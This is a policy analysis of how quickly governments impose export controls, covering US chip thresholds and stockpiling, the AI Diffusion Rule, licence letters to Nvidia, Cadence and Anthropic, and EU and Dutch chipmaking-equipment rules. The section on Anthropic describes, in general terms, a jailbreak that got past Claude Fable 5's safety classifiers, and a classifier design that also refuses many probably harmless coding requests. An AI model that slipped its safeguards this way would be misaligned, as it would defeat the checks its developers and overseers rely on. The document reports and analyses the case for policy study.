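Nvidia designed the H20 for China after the 2023 rule. The chip's TPP was about 30 points below the lower tier's limit, and its density was too low for the other test. It had a fast interconnect again, because BIS no longer measured interconnect speed, and very fast memory, which neither rule counted. Chipmakers thus tend to respond to each new threshold with a chip just below it. A government can respond only by revising the threshold often or by leaving a wide margin, and a wide margin restricts more harmless products.

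### Stockpiles

A new threshold applies to future exports, not to chips a buyer already holds. DeepSeek benefited from this. Its parent company, the investment firm High-Flyer, had bought A100s before the first round of controls, and DeepSeek trained R1 on H800s, which were legal to export until the second round.

Some companies asked BIS to delay the start of such rules so that they could study them. BIS answered that a six-month delay in 2022 would have given Chinese buyers time to acquire key chipmaking tools and to stockpile parts for supercomputers. Epoch AI found that sales of AI computing power grow by a factor of about 2.5 a year. If a buyer's purchases grow at that rate, a two-week delay would let it acquire between 3 and 4 percent of the total stock it holds when the rule takes effect. A one-month delay would let it acquire about 7 percent, and a six-month delay 37 percent. These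 rough figures are probably low, because they assume that the buyer doesn't speed up its purchases once the government has announced a deadline.

BIS delayed most of the 2023 rules by about 30 days to help companies comply. But a temporary licence that softened the companion rule on chipmaking equipment took effect on publication, about three weeks before the restrictions, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Releases Texts of New Chip Export Control Rules* (2023).

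### A temporary category for new items

Since 2012, BIS has also been able to act quickly on items that no control list mentions yet, by placing them in a temporary series called 0Y521. The Y stands for a letter that shows the type of item, such as D for software. BIS needs the agreement of the Defense and State Departments and must find that the item gives a significant military or intelligence advantage, or that foreign policy justifies control. Exporters then normally need a licence for every destination except Canada.

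An item stays in the series for one year. BIS can extend this twice, by a year each time, if the United States has asked the relevant multilateral group to control the item too. After that, only a specific decision by the head of BIS can keep it there. If BIS neither extends the control nor moves the item to a permanent entry, the control ends.

The series was used for AI only once, to control software for analysing geospatial images that let a user mark objects in satellite pictures and train a neural network to find them in other images. The control took effect on 6 January 2020, the day BIS published it, and BIS took comments afterwards. It lapsed after the full three years because Wassenaar never adopted it.

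So the legal delay was as short as in October 2022, and the series had a built-in review, which ECRA's general power lacks. But the review made the control depend heavily on Wassenaar's slow consensus. If BIS had placed AI chips in the series in October 2022, it would have had to persuade Wassenaar to adopt the control by October 2025 or make a special decision to continue it. BIS created permanent entries instead. The series also usually covers every country but Canada, which would have been a poor fit for a control aimed at China.

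### The AI Diffusion Rule

BIS's most ambitious interim final rule never bound anyone in practice. On 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, BIS filed the "Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion" for public inspection. Licence requirements for advanced chips had until then covered about 40 countries, along with companies based in China and similar destinations wherever they operated. The new rule extended them to the whole world and divided the world into three tiers, which Mondaq's *Trump Administration Charts New Path On AI Export Controls* (2025) describes:

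- 19 low-risk destinations, which could generally receive chips without restriction;
- 25 embargoed destinations, China above all, which could receive effectively none;
- all other countries, for which BIS would approve exports up to a limit.

For most countries in the middle tier, the limit was a total of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. Each buyer could also order up to 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, without a licence, and these orders did not count towards the limit. Data-centre companies could get larger amounts if they met security conditions. The rule was meant to stop China from obtaining chips through third countries and to keep the largest computing centres in the United States and its close allies.

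The rule also contained the first American export controls on model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. The controls covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, unless the developer had published the weights.

Exporters usually have to comply with a rule from the day it takes effect. This rule took effect in January, but BIS did not require exporters to comply with most of it until 15 May 2025, 120 days after publication. The delay gave companies time to review their contracts and opponents time to organise. Nvidia had opposed the rule from the start, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025). Several other large technology firms argued that it would burden American business without dealing with the security problem, while some AI companies supported it.

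On 13 May, two days before the deadline, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and told its enforcement staff not to apply it. The department argued that the requirements "would have stifled American innovation" and harmed relations with middle-tier countries, as reported in the Star Tribune's *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets*. BIS promised a formal notice and a replacement, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025).

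BIS took eighteen months to issue the formal notice. It rescinded the country tiers and the controls on model weights in a rule on remote access to chips, released on 16 November 2026 and due to take effect on publication three days later, according to The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). Until then the old text remained in the regulations, and exporters who ignored it relied on an official promise rather than a change in the law. The Legal 500 considers the rescission largely a formality, but a government that can announce in a day that it will not enforce a rule has little reason to hurry to rescind it.

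Delaying the date did harm if the rule was a good one. By the same rough calculation as before, a middle-tier buyer whose purchases grew with the market would have acquired about a quarter of its stock during the 120 days, all of it outside the new limits. The delay mattered less for direct sales to China, because the earlier controls stayed in force. But it spared chip sellers and data-centre operators the expense of reorganising their business in more than a hundred countries and then undoing the work four months later. It also let a new administration decide on a very broad policy before anyone had come to depend on it.

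An immediate start would probably not have saved the rule, since the new administration could have withdrawn it just as easily. Another rule from the same week supports this. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) made chip factories treat certain advanced chips as controlled unless a trusted designer or packaging firm could show otherwise. It took effect on 16 January 2025, with compliance required from 31 January, eleven days after the inauguration. The new administration could have stopped it in those eleven days, but left it in place and tightened it in November 2026. That rule was much narrower and answered industry requests for clearer guidance, which likely mattered more to its survival than its shorter delay.

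### What speed gets wrong

One critic of the October 2022 rule wrote that only a small group of specialists could understand it, and that other companies would stop legitimate trade to be safe. Another reported that BIS had not seemed ready to answer questions about the rule in the days after its release. Others argued that the controls would help Chinese suppliers fill the gap. BIS rejected the claim that hardly anyone could understand the rule but accepted many of the specific points.

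Some problems in the 2022 rule were plain mistakes. BIS had unintentionally placed technology for the newly listed computers under a national security control. The company that noticed the error said it created a licence requirement for every country except Canada and for deemed exports, which are releases of technology to foreign persons inside the United States. BIS agreed and removed the control in November 2023, about thirteen months after it began. The 2022 rule also measured chips in "operations" without defining the word, so two engineers could calculate different scores for the same chip. It also covered items anywhere on the control list that matched the new chips' performance, so exporters had to check products in unrelated categories. The 2023 rule fixed this by naming nine specific entries.

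The 2023 corrections contained errors of their own. They refer readers several times to a Note 4 on the chip entry, which has only three notes. In April 2024 BIS issued another interim final rule, which "corrects inadvertent errors", as quoted in Visual Compliance's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2024). BIS also used the rule to answer questions from industry. For example, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Releases Clarifications of Export Control Rules* (2024) confirmed that the requirement to notify BIS before exporting a lower-tier chip also applied to computers containing one. BIS later amended and clarified its December 2024 rule on foreign-made goods 45 days after releasing it.

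A comment period before the rule took effect would probably have caught most of these mistakes, since exporters found them quickly once the text was public. It is less clear whether it would have caught the interconnect loophole, which did far more damage to the policy, because the engineers best placed to notice the loophole worked for companies that could profit from it. In October 2022, BIS asked whether a broader or different control on chips was warranted. It had all the comments by the end of January 2023 and released the new test 259 days later. Even with the power to act immediately, BIS took a year to respond after Nvidia adapted to the rule in about a month.

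Whether it is safe to publish a draft rule first depends on what already controls the item. One commenter wanted BIS to go back to often proposing rules before adopting them, as it did in the early 2010s. BIS replied that those proposals mostly concerned items moving from the stricter munitions rules, so the old control stayed in force while people commented. AI chips and chipmaking tools had no comparable control, so buyers would have learned from a draft what to order before the new rule took effect.

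BIS can also soften an immediate rule by issuing a temporary general licence. The one it issued in October 2022 let companies based outside China and certain other countries continue to assemble, test and distribute the newly controlled chips in China for customers elsewhere. It ran until 7 April 2023, which gave those companies 168 days from the start of the chip controls to adjust. Chinese customers could not use it to stockpile the chips.

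## Licence orders sent to a single company

BIS can also impose a licence requirement without issuing a rule, by sending a company an "is informed" letter. As soon as the letter arrives, the company needs a licence for the exports described in it. Before 2026, the best-known letters stopped sales of chips and chip-design software to China. In June 2026 the Commerce Department sent one to Anthropic, which within hours switched off its two newest AI models for all customers worldwide.

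### How the letter works

Section 4813(a)(15) of ECRA authorises these notices, and part 744 of the EAR contains the details. Many of the catch-all and end-user controls in that part include both a power to send notices and a general prohibition that applies when an exporter knows an item is going to a forbidden use or user. BIS may struggle to prove what an exporter knew. A notice avoids this problem because the company then needs a licence whatever it believes about its customer.

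The letter can be short. The text of the military-intelligence control, which Commerce used against Anthropic, requires the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) only to specify the exports and find an "unacceptable risk" that a military-intelligence body in certain countries will use or obtain the item. BIS does not have to present evidence. The company may apply for a licence, but it must disclose everything it knows about the suspected use, and officials start from a presumption of denial.

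The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can send these orders without any legal delay, because it needs neither a comment period nor publication in the Federal Register. An order can even stop goods that have already left the country. *Conforming Changes to Certain End-User/End-Use Based Controls in the EAR* (BIS, 2008) clarified that, under the controls on nuclear, missile, chemical and biological uses, a company notified while a shipment is in transit must halt it until BIS grants a licence.

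The government does not make the letters public, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. Secrecy can keep a suspected buyer from learning what officials know, but it also means that customers and competitors may learn of a control only when the recipient reports it to investors. Just Security adds that letters often come before broader public restrictions. BIS can use a letter to restrict the main supplier while it drafts a rule for everyone else.

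### Chips and chip-design software

On 26 August 2022 the US government told Nvidia by letter that it needed a licence, effective immediately, to export its A100 chip and the forthcoming H100 to China, Hong Kong and Russia, according to the company filing quoted in WorldECR's *New licence requirement may force NVIDIA to 'transition' operations out of China*. The legal ground was a risk of military use. BIS rarely sent such letters at the time, according to *Trade Matters* (2022), a newsletter from the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. ITPro's *US imposes sanctions on Nvidia's chip sales in China* reported that the letter affected $400 million of sales that Nvidia had already booked for the quarter.

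The government softened the order within a week. By 1 September it had allowed Nvidia to keep developing the H100, support American users of the A100 until March 2023 and ship orders through its Hong Kong facility until September 2023, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Gets US Govt Approval for H100 Circuit Exports* (2022). Officials had apparently not considered, or not had time to determine, how much of Nvidia's own work passed through China.

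BIS released the public rule on 7 October, 42 days after the letter, and the letter looks like an early draft of it. Besides the named chips, the letter covered any future Nvidia chip that matched the A100 in both peak performance and the speed of its connections to other chips. The October rule applied the same two-part test to all exporters. The letter stopped A100 sales quickly, but it also meant that Nvidia, the company with the most to gain from a loophole, had known the test since August and had six extra weeks to look for one. This may explain how it had the A800 ready so soon after the rule.

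In April 2025 BIS sent Nvidia another letter, about the H20, which the company had designed to fall below the 2023 thresholds. BIS did not need to work out a new threshold first, because a letter can name a product.

A month later BIS turned to the firms that sell electronic design automation software, which engineers use to design chips. On 23 May 2025 it told the American firm Cadence that the company needed a licence whenever a party to the transaction was in China, or was a Chinese military end user anywhere, according to the filing quoted in TipRanks' *Cadence restoring access for affected customers as BIS rescinds license notice*. Its rival Synopsys received a letter on 29 May, so for six days only one of the two competitors was restricted. Synopsys (2025) suspended its financial guidance for the year the same day. BIS also restricted Germany's Siemens. On 2 July, 40 days after it had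 notified Cadence, BIS withdrew the requirements with immediate effect, as Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Rescinds Is-Informed Letter Restrictions for Chip Design, Energy Companies* (2025) reported.

These letters seem to have been a bargaining move. Trivium China's *US lifts ban on EDA software sales to China* (2025) describes them as a response to Beijing's slow approval of rare earth exports, a delay that Washington thought breached the Geneva trade agreement. The administration lifted the restrictions as the two countries carried out a trade deal, according to Bloomberg Law's *Chip Design Software Makers Win US Reprieve in China Trade Deal* (2025). Officials may also have seen a military risk in the software, but it is hard to see why that risk would have ended with the trade dispute.

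### The order to Anthropic

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026. Both run on the same underlying model. Fable 5, the public version, had strong safeguards, including smaller AI systems, called classifiers, that blocked requests that looked like hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners who used it to defend software. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

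Researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, then found a "jailbreak", a way of getting past Fable 5's safeguards. According to ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod*, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised it with the administration on Thursday. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. The letter required Anthropic, until further notice, to apply for a licence before exporting either model to any destination or giving access to any foreign person "wherever located", as quoted in Newstimes' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The requirement covered foreign employees at Anthropic's offices. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties.

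The company reportedly had as little as ninety minutes to comply, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. It had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all users, including Americans.

The order came about a day after the warning to the White House. It took effect at once, and access ended the same evening. Chip controls have never worked this fast in practice, because buyers keep the chips they have already imported, while customers of a hosted model have nothing to stockpile.

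Anthropic could in principle have applied for licences, but the procedure is designed for individual transactions, and the company had deployed the model to hundreds of millions of people. It negotiated instead. Its technical staff met the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, and other officials at the Commerce Department on 15 June. By then more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts had signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions.

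On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which lifted the controls on Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees, as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* reported. The list included more than 100 American institutions, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026), and Lutnick kept the right to change it at any time. The controls on Fable 5 stayed in place. Mythos 5 came back first even though it was the less protected model, presumably because the government could choose who received it.

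Lutnick lifted the controls on 30 June, eighteen days after imposing them, and Fable 5 was available again on 1 July. Mythos 5 remained limited to approved organisations. DW reported that, in return, Anthropic agreed to look for and deal with security risks, work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick said he could reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

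According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases, though it also blocked more harmless coding requests. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, and offered staff and computing power for joint research. Some of this continued almost two years of earlier cooperation, so it is hard to tell how much the order added. But a letter about two products had led to promises about future ones, which Lutnick could enforce by sending another letter.

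### Two accounts of the danger

The administration's case rests on what the model could do if its safeguards failed. Anthropic itself describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts, and Fable 5 is the same model with more safeguards. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Sacks says that the government asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused (Rozenshtein 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). An unnamed White House official called the order "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us".

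In the letter, Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models. Semafor reported that officials also thought Anthropic had released Mythos to partners too closely linked to China, apparently meaning a South Korean telecommunications company. That would be a reason to control Mythos 5 even if Fable 5's safeguards were sound.

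Anthropic described a much smaller problem in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). According to the company, the technique amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws, and it had turned up a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. When Anthropic gave other models the same task, Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, but every model Anthropic tested could do that too, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. If these results are right, a foreign intelligence service could get everything the bypass offered from a Chinese model.

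Anthropic also explained why its safeguards had blocked such ordinary work. It sets the classifiers to refuse many requests that are probably harmless, so that an attacker who gets slightly past them still reaches nothing dangerous. In Anthropic's view, Amazon's technique had got only these probably harmless requests past the classifiers.

The published evidence about the demonstration favours Anthropic. The government disclosed no specific threat. According to Anthropic, the Commerce Department's testers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were extremely strong. Anthropic had an interest in the outcome, but it named the models it compared, so others could repeat the test.

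The order may still have been reasonable on the day it was issued. Officials had to judge what abilities a better jailbreak might unlock, and Anthropic accepts that someone will probably find one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities. A short suspension was defensible while the report was only a day old. Its actual length is harder to defend, because Anthropic had pointed to the same abilities in other models on the first evening and the restrictions on Fable 5 lasted another eighteen days.

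Some critics suspected that the government issued the June order to hurt Anthropic. Earlier in the year the Pentagon had declared the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict comparable models from other companies. A commentator in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* concluded that officials were probably not very frightened by the model and wanted to hurt the company. Later events fit this theory less well. Two weeks after the order, the administration asked OpenAI to limit a release too, and it lifted the controls on Anthropic while the Pentagon dispute was still in court.

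### Problems with the procedure

Lutnick relied on two provisions, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), and neither fits the order well.

One basis for Lutnick's order was section 744.22 of the EAR, the control on military intelligence. The Bureau of Industry and Security created it in *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls and Controls on Specific Activities* (2021), after Congress had added foreign military intelligence services to ECRA. It covers those services in a defined set of countries, including China, Russia, Belarus and Venezuela. Lutnick's order, by contrast, covered every country and every foreign person, so it required a licence even for a Canadian programmer in Toronto. Mayer Brown knew of no precedent for a worldwide licence requirement on military intelligence grounds.

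Commerce could point out in its defence that the regulation also covers the risk of diversion, and that a Chinese intelligence officer could open an account through almost any country. But if that were enough, BIS could use section 744.22 to stop any product from going anywhere, because any buyer might pass it on, and there would have been little point in naming countries in the regulation.

The regulation also defines a military-intelligence end use narrowly, as work such as building, operating or repairing military equipment for one of these services. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Lutnick did not explain which of these uses the models made possible. BIS could avoid this problem by arguing that the services themselves might obtain the models, since the regulation covers end users as well as end uses.

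The other provision was section 4817(b)(1) of ECRA, the power to impose interim controls on emerging technology. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power before. The section seems to require several departments to identify the technology first, and BIS's list of controls under it includes no general-purpose AI models. The general notice power in section 4813(a)(15) would have been a simpler basis, but it would not have settled whether using a model remotely is an export. That question is one of the issues in a lawsuit an Anthropic customer filed on 23 June.

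Chris McGuire, a former State Department and White House official, told ChinaTalk that the Biden administration generally exempted controls on new technology from the deemed export rule, which covers foreign employees' access, because of the effect on American business. Rozenshtein warned that enforcing the restriction on Anthropic's foreign employees could keep the models from some of the researchers the company needed to fix the problem. Those employees had no exemption until the letter of 26 June, and then only for Mythos 5.

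In July, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that the order had not gone through an interagency review and that the law did not require one (S&P Global, 2026). The State, Defense and Energy Departments review licence applications but do not have to approve a letter, which saves time. Commerce must still consult them when it uses section 4813, but it may have met that duty, since consultation can be informal. Kessler's answer is much harder to reconcile with the joint process in section 4817, which Lutnick had chosen to cite.

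Four members of Congress, Democrats Sam Liccardo and Ted Lieu and Republicans Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin, had sent Lutnick twelve questions about this a month earlier, on 18 June (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They asked which legal powers Commerce was using and whether it had followed the process in section 4817. They also asked what evidence there was for the military-intelligence risk, who had evaluated it, and whether other models, including freely downloadable ones, had the same abilities. Other questions covered whether Anthropic had had a chance to fix the problem first, what criteria would end the restriction, and who would decide. They requested a reply by 26 June.

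Lutnick's second letter to Anthropic went out on that date, but it did not supply the criteria. Lutnick wrote only that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain partners. At the July hearing, Kessler said that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risk, and that CAISI was the part of the department that made such assessments. Kessler did not describe the findings. The three commitments in the letter of 30 June come closest to exit criteria, but they describe how Anthropic must behave and don't specify how safe a model must be, so another developer could not use them to judge whether its own model was at risk of an order. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reports that nothing about the episode appeared in the Federal Register, so developers could not find guidance there either.

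### From one letter to a licensing system

Ten days before the licence order, President Trump had signed an executive order on advanced AI. It directed agencies to set up a voluntary framework for developers to show the government their models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any mandatory licensing. On 26 June, the day of the second letter to Anthropic, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. The government had issued no public order to OpenAI by 8 July, when Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

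Adam Conner argued in August, in Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, that these steps together amount to licensing, though none does alone. Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had reached much the same view in June. Kessler's testimony is probably the best evidence for this view. When a congressman asked whether the government could make the next developer come forward voluntarily, Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they did not follow the executive order's path.

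"Licensing" may not be the right word for this, because an ordinary licensing law has published criteria, an application and usually a deadline. The administration finished its framework in early August but declined to publish it. In October, Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders still did not know which models it covered, who had access to it, or whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

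BIS's preference for private orders also shows in its use of the Entity List, which is public and gives every exporter the same notice. By July 2026 BIS had made no additions to the list since October 2025, the longest gap since 2008. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House committee, complained that the administration was increasingly making major policy through private letters to individual companies.

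### Proposals for change

Most critics of the June order accept that the government should be able to stop a dangerous release. Days before the order, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in an essay quoted by Rozenshtein that the government should be able to block a model that presents unacceptable risks "in light of third-party assessment". He also wanted protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". Rozenshtein agrees that Congress should act if Washington intends to switch models on and off, and calls for a statute with meaningful standards and a defined process. The Atlantic Council would start with executive changes but prefers legislation, because the next administration could undo those changes.

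An outside assessment would have been useful in June, when the dispute was largely about whether weaker models could do the same things. But it would have taken time, and a power that officials could use only after one would not help if a jailbreak were already spreading online. Conner's proposal deals with this better. Congress would let the executive restrict a model temporarily, but the government would have to disclose the order, courts could review it, and Congress might be able to override it.

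Some arguments also favour keeping the letter roughly as it is. Kessler told the committee that more regulation does not mean more national security. Legislators writing criteria today would be guessing at the dangers future models might pose, and a developer could use the criteria to stay just outside them, as Nvidia did with the chip thresholds. Officials can also correct a letter easily. They eased Nvidia's within a week and Anthropic's within two, and a Commerce spokesman, Benno Kass, cited the speed of the Mythos decision as a success. This case for the letter depends on officials using the power for the danger it was meant for, and the chip-design letters of 2025 are a reason to doubt that they always will.

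Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could act quickly and still treat companies alike by putting AI models above a certain capability level in 0Y521, its temporary series for unlisted items. Every developer could read the control, and the series' one-year limit would force officials to review it. The threshold would be hard to set. BIS can calculate a chip's performance from its specifications, but it would have to judge a model's hacking ability from tests that experts still dispute, and that ability also depends on safeguards the developer can change overnight.

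Congress could also keep these letters but limit how long each one lasts. If a letter expired after thirty days unless BIS published its reasons, officials could still have acted against Fable 5 on the same evening. The June order lasted less than thirty days, so the limit would not have affected it, but BIS would have had to publish its reasons to keep the restrictions on Cadence for the last ten of their forty days.

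## How EU member states, Japan and the UK add controls of their own

Most governments that host bottleneck technologies can usually add an item to a control list without passing a new statute, though they cannot stop a company's exports as easily as the US Commerce Department can. The 27 member states of the European Union (EU) share one list, but each issues its own licences and can control further items by itself. The Netherlands used this power to restrict chipmaking machines in 2023, and in 2024 it brought an extension into force in one day. Japan and the UK also add items by executive order under existing statutes.

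### The EU's common list

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2021/821* applies directly in every member state. Its Annex I lists the dual-use items that need a licence to leave the EU. National authorities decide whether to grant each licence, which is then valid throughout the EU. The European Commission does not process applications or prosecute violators. CSIS points out that a government could therefore comply with the regulation by requiring licences and then approving every application.

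The Commission updates Annex I by delegated act, a rule that EU legislators have authorised it to make on a limited subject. It consults experts from each member state, adopts the text and sends it to the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments. Either body can block the act within two months, and either can extend that period by another two. The act can take effect sooner only if both confirm they will not object. According to Baker McKenzie's *The EU Commission's delegated Regulation updating Annex I*, the list usually changes at least once a year.

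The Commission may amend Annex I only in line with commitments that the member states or the EU have accepted in the international export control groups or under treaties. It cannot list a new chipmaking machine simply because it considers the machine dangerous.

The regulation has an urgent procedure, under which a delegated act takes effect immediately and Parliament or the Council can object afterwards. This resembles an American interim final rule. But the Commission can use it only to remove destinations from the EU's general licences, which let exporters ship certain items to certain countries without applying each time. There is no urgent procedure for adding an item to the common list, so a government that wants to control something new within days must use its national powers.

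### Notices to a single exporter

Article 4 of the regulation is the closest European equivalent of an "is informed" letter. A national authority tells an exporter that an unlisted item is or may be intended for a particular use, and the exporter then needs a licence. The authority does not have to publish the notice or consult anyone first, so the law imposes no delay. It must tell the other member states and the Commission afterwards, unless the matter is too sensitive.

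Customs officers can also hold goods while officials decide whether to require a licence. If a German company ships through Rotterdam, for example, the Dutch authorities can stop the shipment and ask Germany whether it wants to require one. Germany normally has ten working days to answer, or thirty in exceptional cases. If it does not reply, the Dutch must release the goods.

However, Article 4 covers only three uses:

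- chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and missiles that can deliver them;
- military use in a country under an arms embargo;
- parts for military goods that someone exported from the EU illegally.

An ordinary chip factory or a commercial AI developer does not fit any of these. Even military use in China may not qualify, because the regulation counts only arms embargoes imposed through certain formal acts of the Council, the UN Security Council or the Organisation for Security and Co-operation in Europe. The EU's embargo on China comes from a 1989 political declaration by EU leaders, so on a plain reading it does not count, though a national authority might take a broader view. A European government would have struggled to use Article 4 for an order like the one to Anthropic, which covered every destination and every foreign user.

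An exporter that knows its goods are intended for one of the three uses must tell the authorities, who then decide whether it needs a licence. Member states may also require a licence as soon as the exporter has grounds to suspect such a use. The European Commission's *Information on measures adopted by Member States* (2026), a note in the EU's Official Journal of 8 May 2026, shows that 16 states have done so, although Belgium's rule covers only Flanders and Wallonia. The other 11, including the Netherlands, Germany and France, have not.

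An Austrian company that suspects its customer of supplying a missile programme must therefore apply for a licence, while a Dutch company with the same suspicion has no such duty under Article 4 until it knows about the use or the government informs it. This gives Dutch sellers some reason not to investigate doubtful customers closely. The rule is also weaker in the Netherlands, home of ASML, and in Germany, home of Carl Zeiss, which makes the optics for ASML's EUV machines.

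### National lists and how other states can use them

Article 9 is much broader and lets a member state ban the export of any unlisted dual-use item, or require a license for it, for reasons of public security or human rights. The state must notify the Commission and the other member states without delay and give its precise reasons, but it does not need their approval. The regulation sets no waiting period, so national law determines how soon the control can start.

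A national control is easy to avoid inside a single market, where most goods cross borders freely. A Dutch dealer could sell a listed machine to a Belgian company, which could then export it from Antwerp. Article 11 lets states close part of this gap by requiring a licence for a transfer to another member state if the seller or the authorities know that the item's final destination is outside the EU and that nobody will process it on the way. The rule does not help if the real destination is hidden from them. By May 2026, 14 states had adopted some form of it, including the Netherlands and Germany but not France, Italy or Spain.

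Article 10 lets one member state require a licence for an item on another's national list. It was a new provision in 2021, according to Steptoe's *Revised EU dual-use regulation to enter into force*. Once a state has listed an item under Article 9 and the Commission has published the list, another state's authority can impose the requirement by informing an exporter that the item may be intended for a use that threatens public security or human rights.

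So when the Dutch list a machine, exporters in other member states do not automatically need a licence for it. Their governments have to impose the requirement exporter by exporter, and some may choose not to. But they can rely on the Dutch list without writing their own, and can act on a wider range of dangers than Article 4 allows.

The European Studies Unit at the University of Liège (ESU, 2023) reported that the Commission published the first compilation of national lists on 20 October 2023. The compilation contained the Dutch and Spanish lists, according to VATupdate's *The European Commission publishes a summary of national control lists* (2023). By then the Dutch rule on chipmaking equipment had been in force for seven weeks, during which no other state could use Article 10 to support it. The delay probably mattered little for ASML's lithography machines, which the company ships itself,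 but such a delay could matter more for smaller tools that several firms sell.

### The Dutch rules on chipmaking equipment

The Dutch government had kept ASML's extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines out of China since 2019, partly because of American pressure. ASML could still sell China its deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, which use longer-wavelength light. The best of these print through a thin film of water, a technique called immersion, and can make fairly advanced chips if a factory exposes the same layer of the chip several times.

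On 8 March 2023 the trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, announced that the Netherlands would require licences for more chipmaking equipment. The government published the rule on 30 June, and it took effect on 1 September, 177 days after the announcement and 63 days after publication.

The government did not need a new law because a 2008 decree lets the Minister of Foreign Affairs use Article 9 by ministerial order, without a vote in parliament. The rule did not name China, so a machine for Taiwan needed a licence just as one for China did. The difference would come from how officials treated the two countries' applications. Schreinemacher described Dutch policy as "country-neutral", with officials considering the product, its use, the end user and the destination in each case.

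The main threshold for immersion machines was the ability to line up each layer of a chip with the one below to within 1.50 nanometres. The rule covered ASML's NXT:2000i and later models but not the older NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i.

The practical delay was longer than 177 days because ASML obtained licences to keep shipping newly listed machines to China until the end of 2023. Some Chinese factories could therefore receive these machines more than nine months after Schreinemacher's announcement, although the government partly revoked one of the licences shortly before it expired.

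China's imports of chipmaking equipment rose when Dutch and Japanese controls were about to start. They reached $5 billion in June and July 2023, up from $2.9 billion in the same months of 2022, according to a Financial Times analysis of customs data cited by CSIS. Most of the equipment came from the Netherlands and Japan. The timing suggests that much of the 72 percent increase was stockpiling, though China was also building many new factories, which may explain some of it.

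The next change was far quicker. On 6 September 2024 Schreinemacher's successor, Reinette Klever, announced that more DUV machines, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, would need a Dutch export licence. The requirement took effect the following day. Klever said technological advances had increased the security risks of exporting this equipment.

The Dutch government chose the long delay in 2023, presumably to let companies prepare. Dutch and EU law did not require it, since the 2024 rule had the same legal basis and took effect overnight. Acting that quickly was easier in 2024 because ASML already needed an American licence to send these two models to certain advanced Chinese factories. The new rule largely moved the licensing decision from the US government to the Dutch one, as ASML noted on the day of the announcement. A sudden control on previously unrestricted machines would have disrupted far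 more contracts.

The government did not routinely impose controls overnight. On 15 January 2025 Klever announced licence requirements for further items, including measuring and testing equipment and software for optimising chip production, which were due to take effect 76 days later, on 1 April. In October 2024 the Netherlands had also announced national controls on items related to quantum technology, semiconductors and additive manufacturing, which includes industrial 3D printing.

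ASML complied with these rules, but its chief executive at the time, Peter Wennink, warned in January 2023 that China would develop the machines itself if it could not buy them. The prototype in Shenzhen gives this warning some support. But China had already begun a major effort to replace foreign chip technology in 2018, after American controls on the telecommunications company ZTE, so the Dutch rules can at most have sped up that effort. ASML also had a commercial interest in the question. It said that neither the 2023 rule nor the 2024 extension would materially change its financial outlook.

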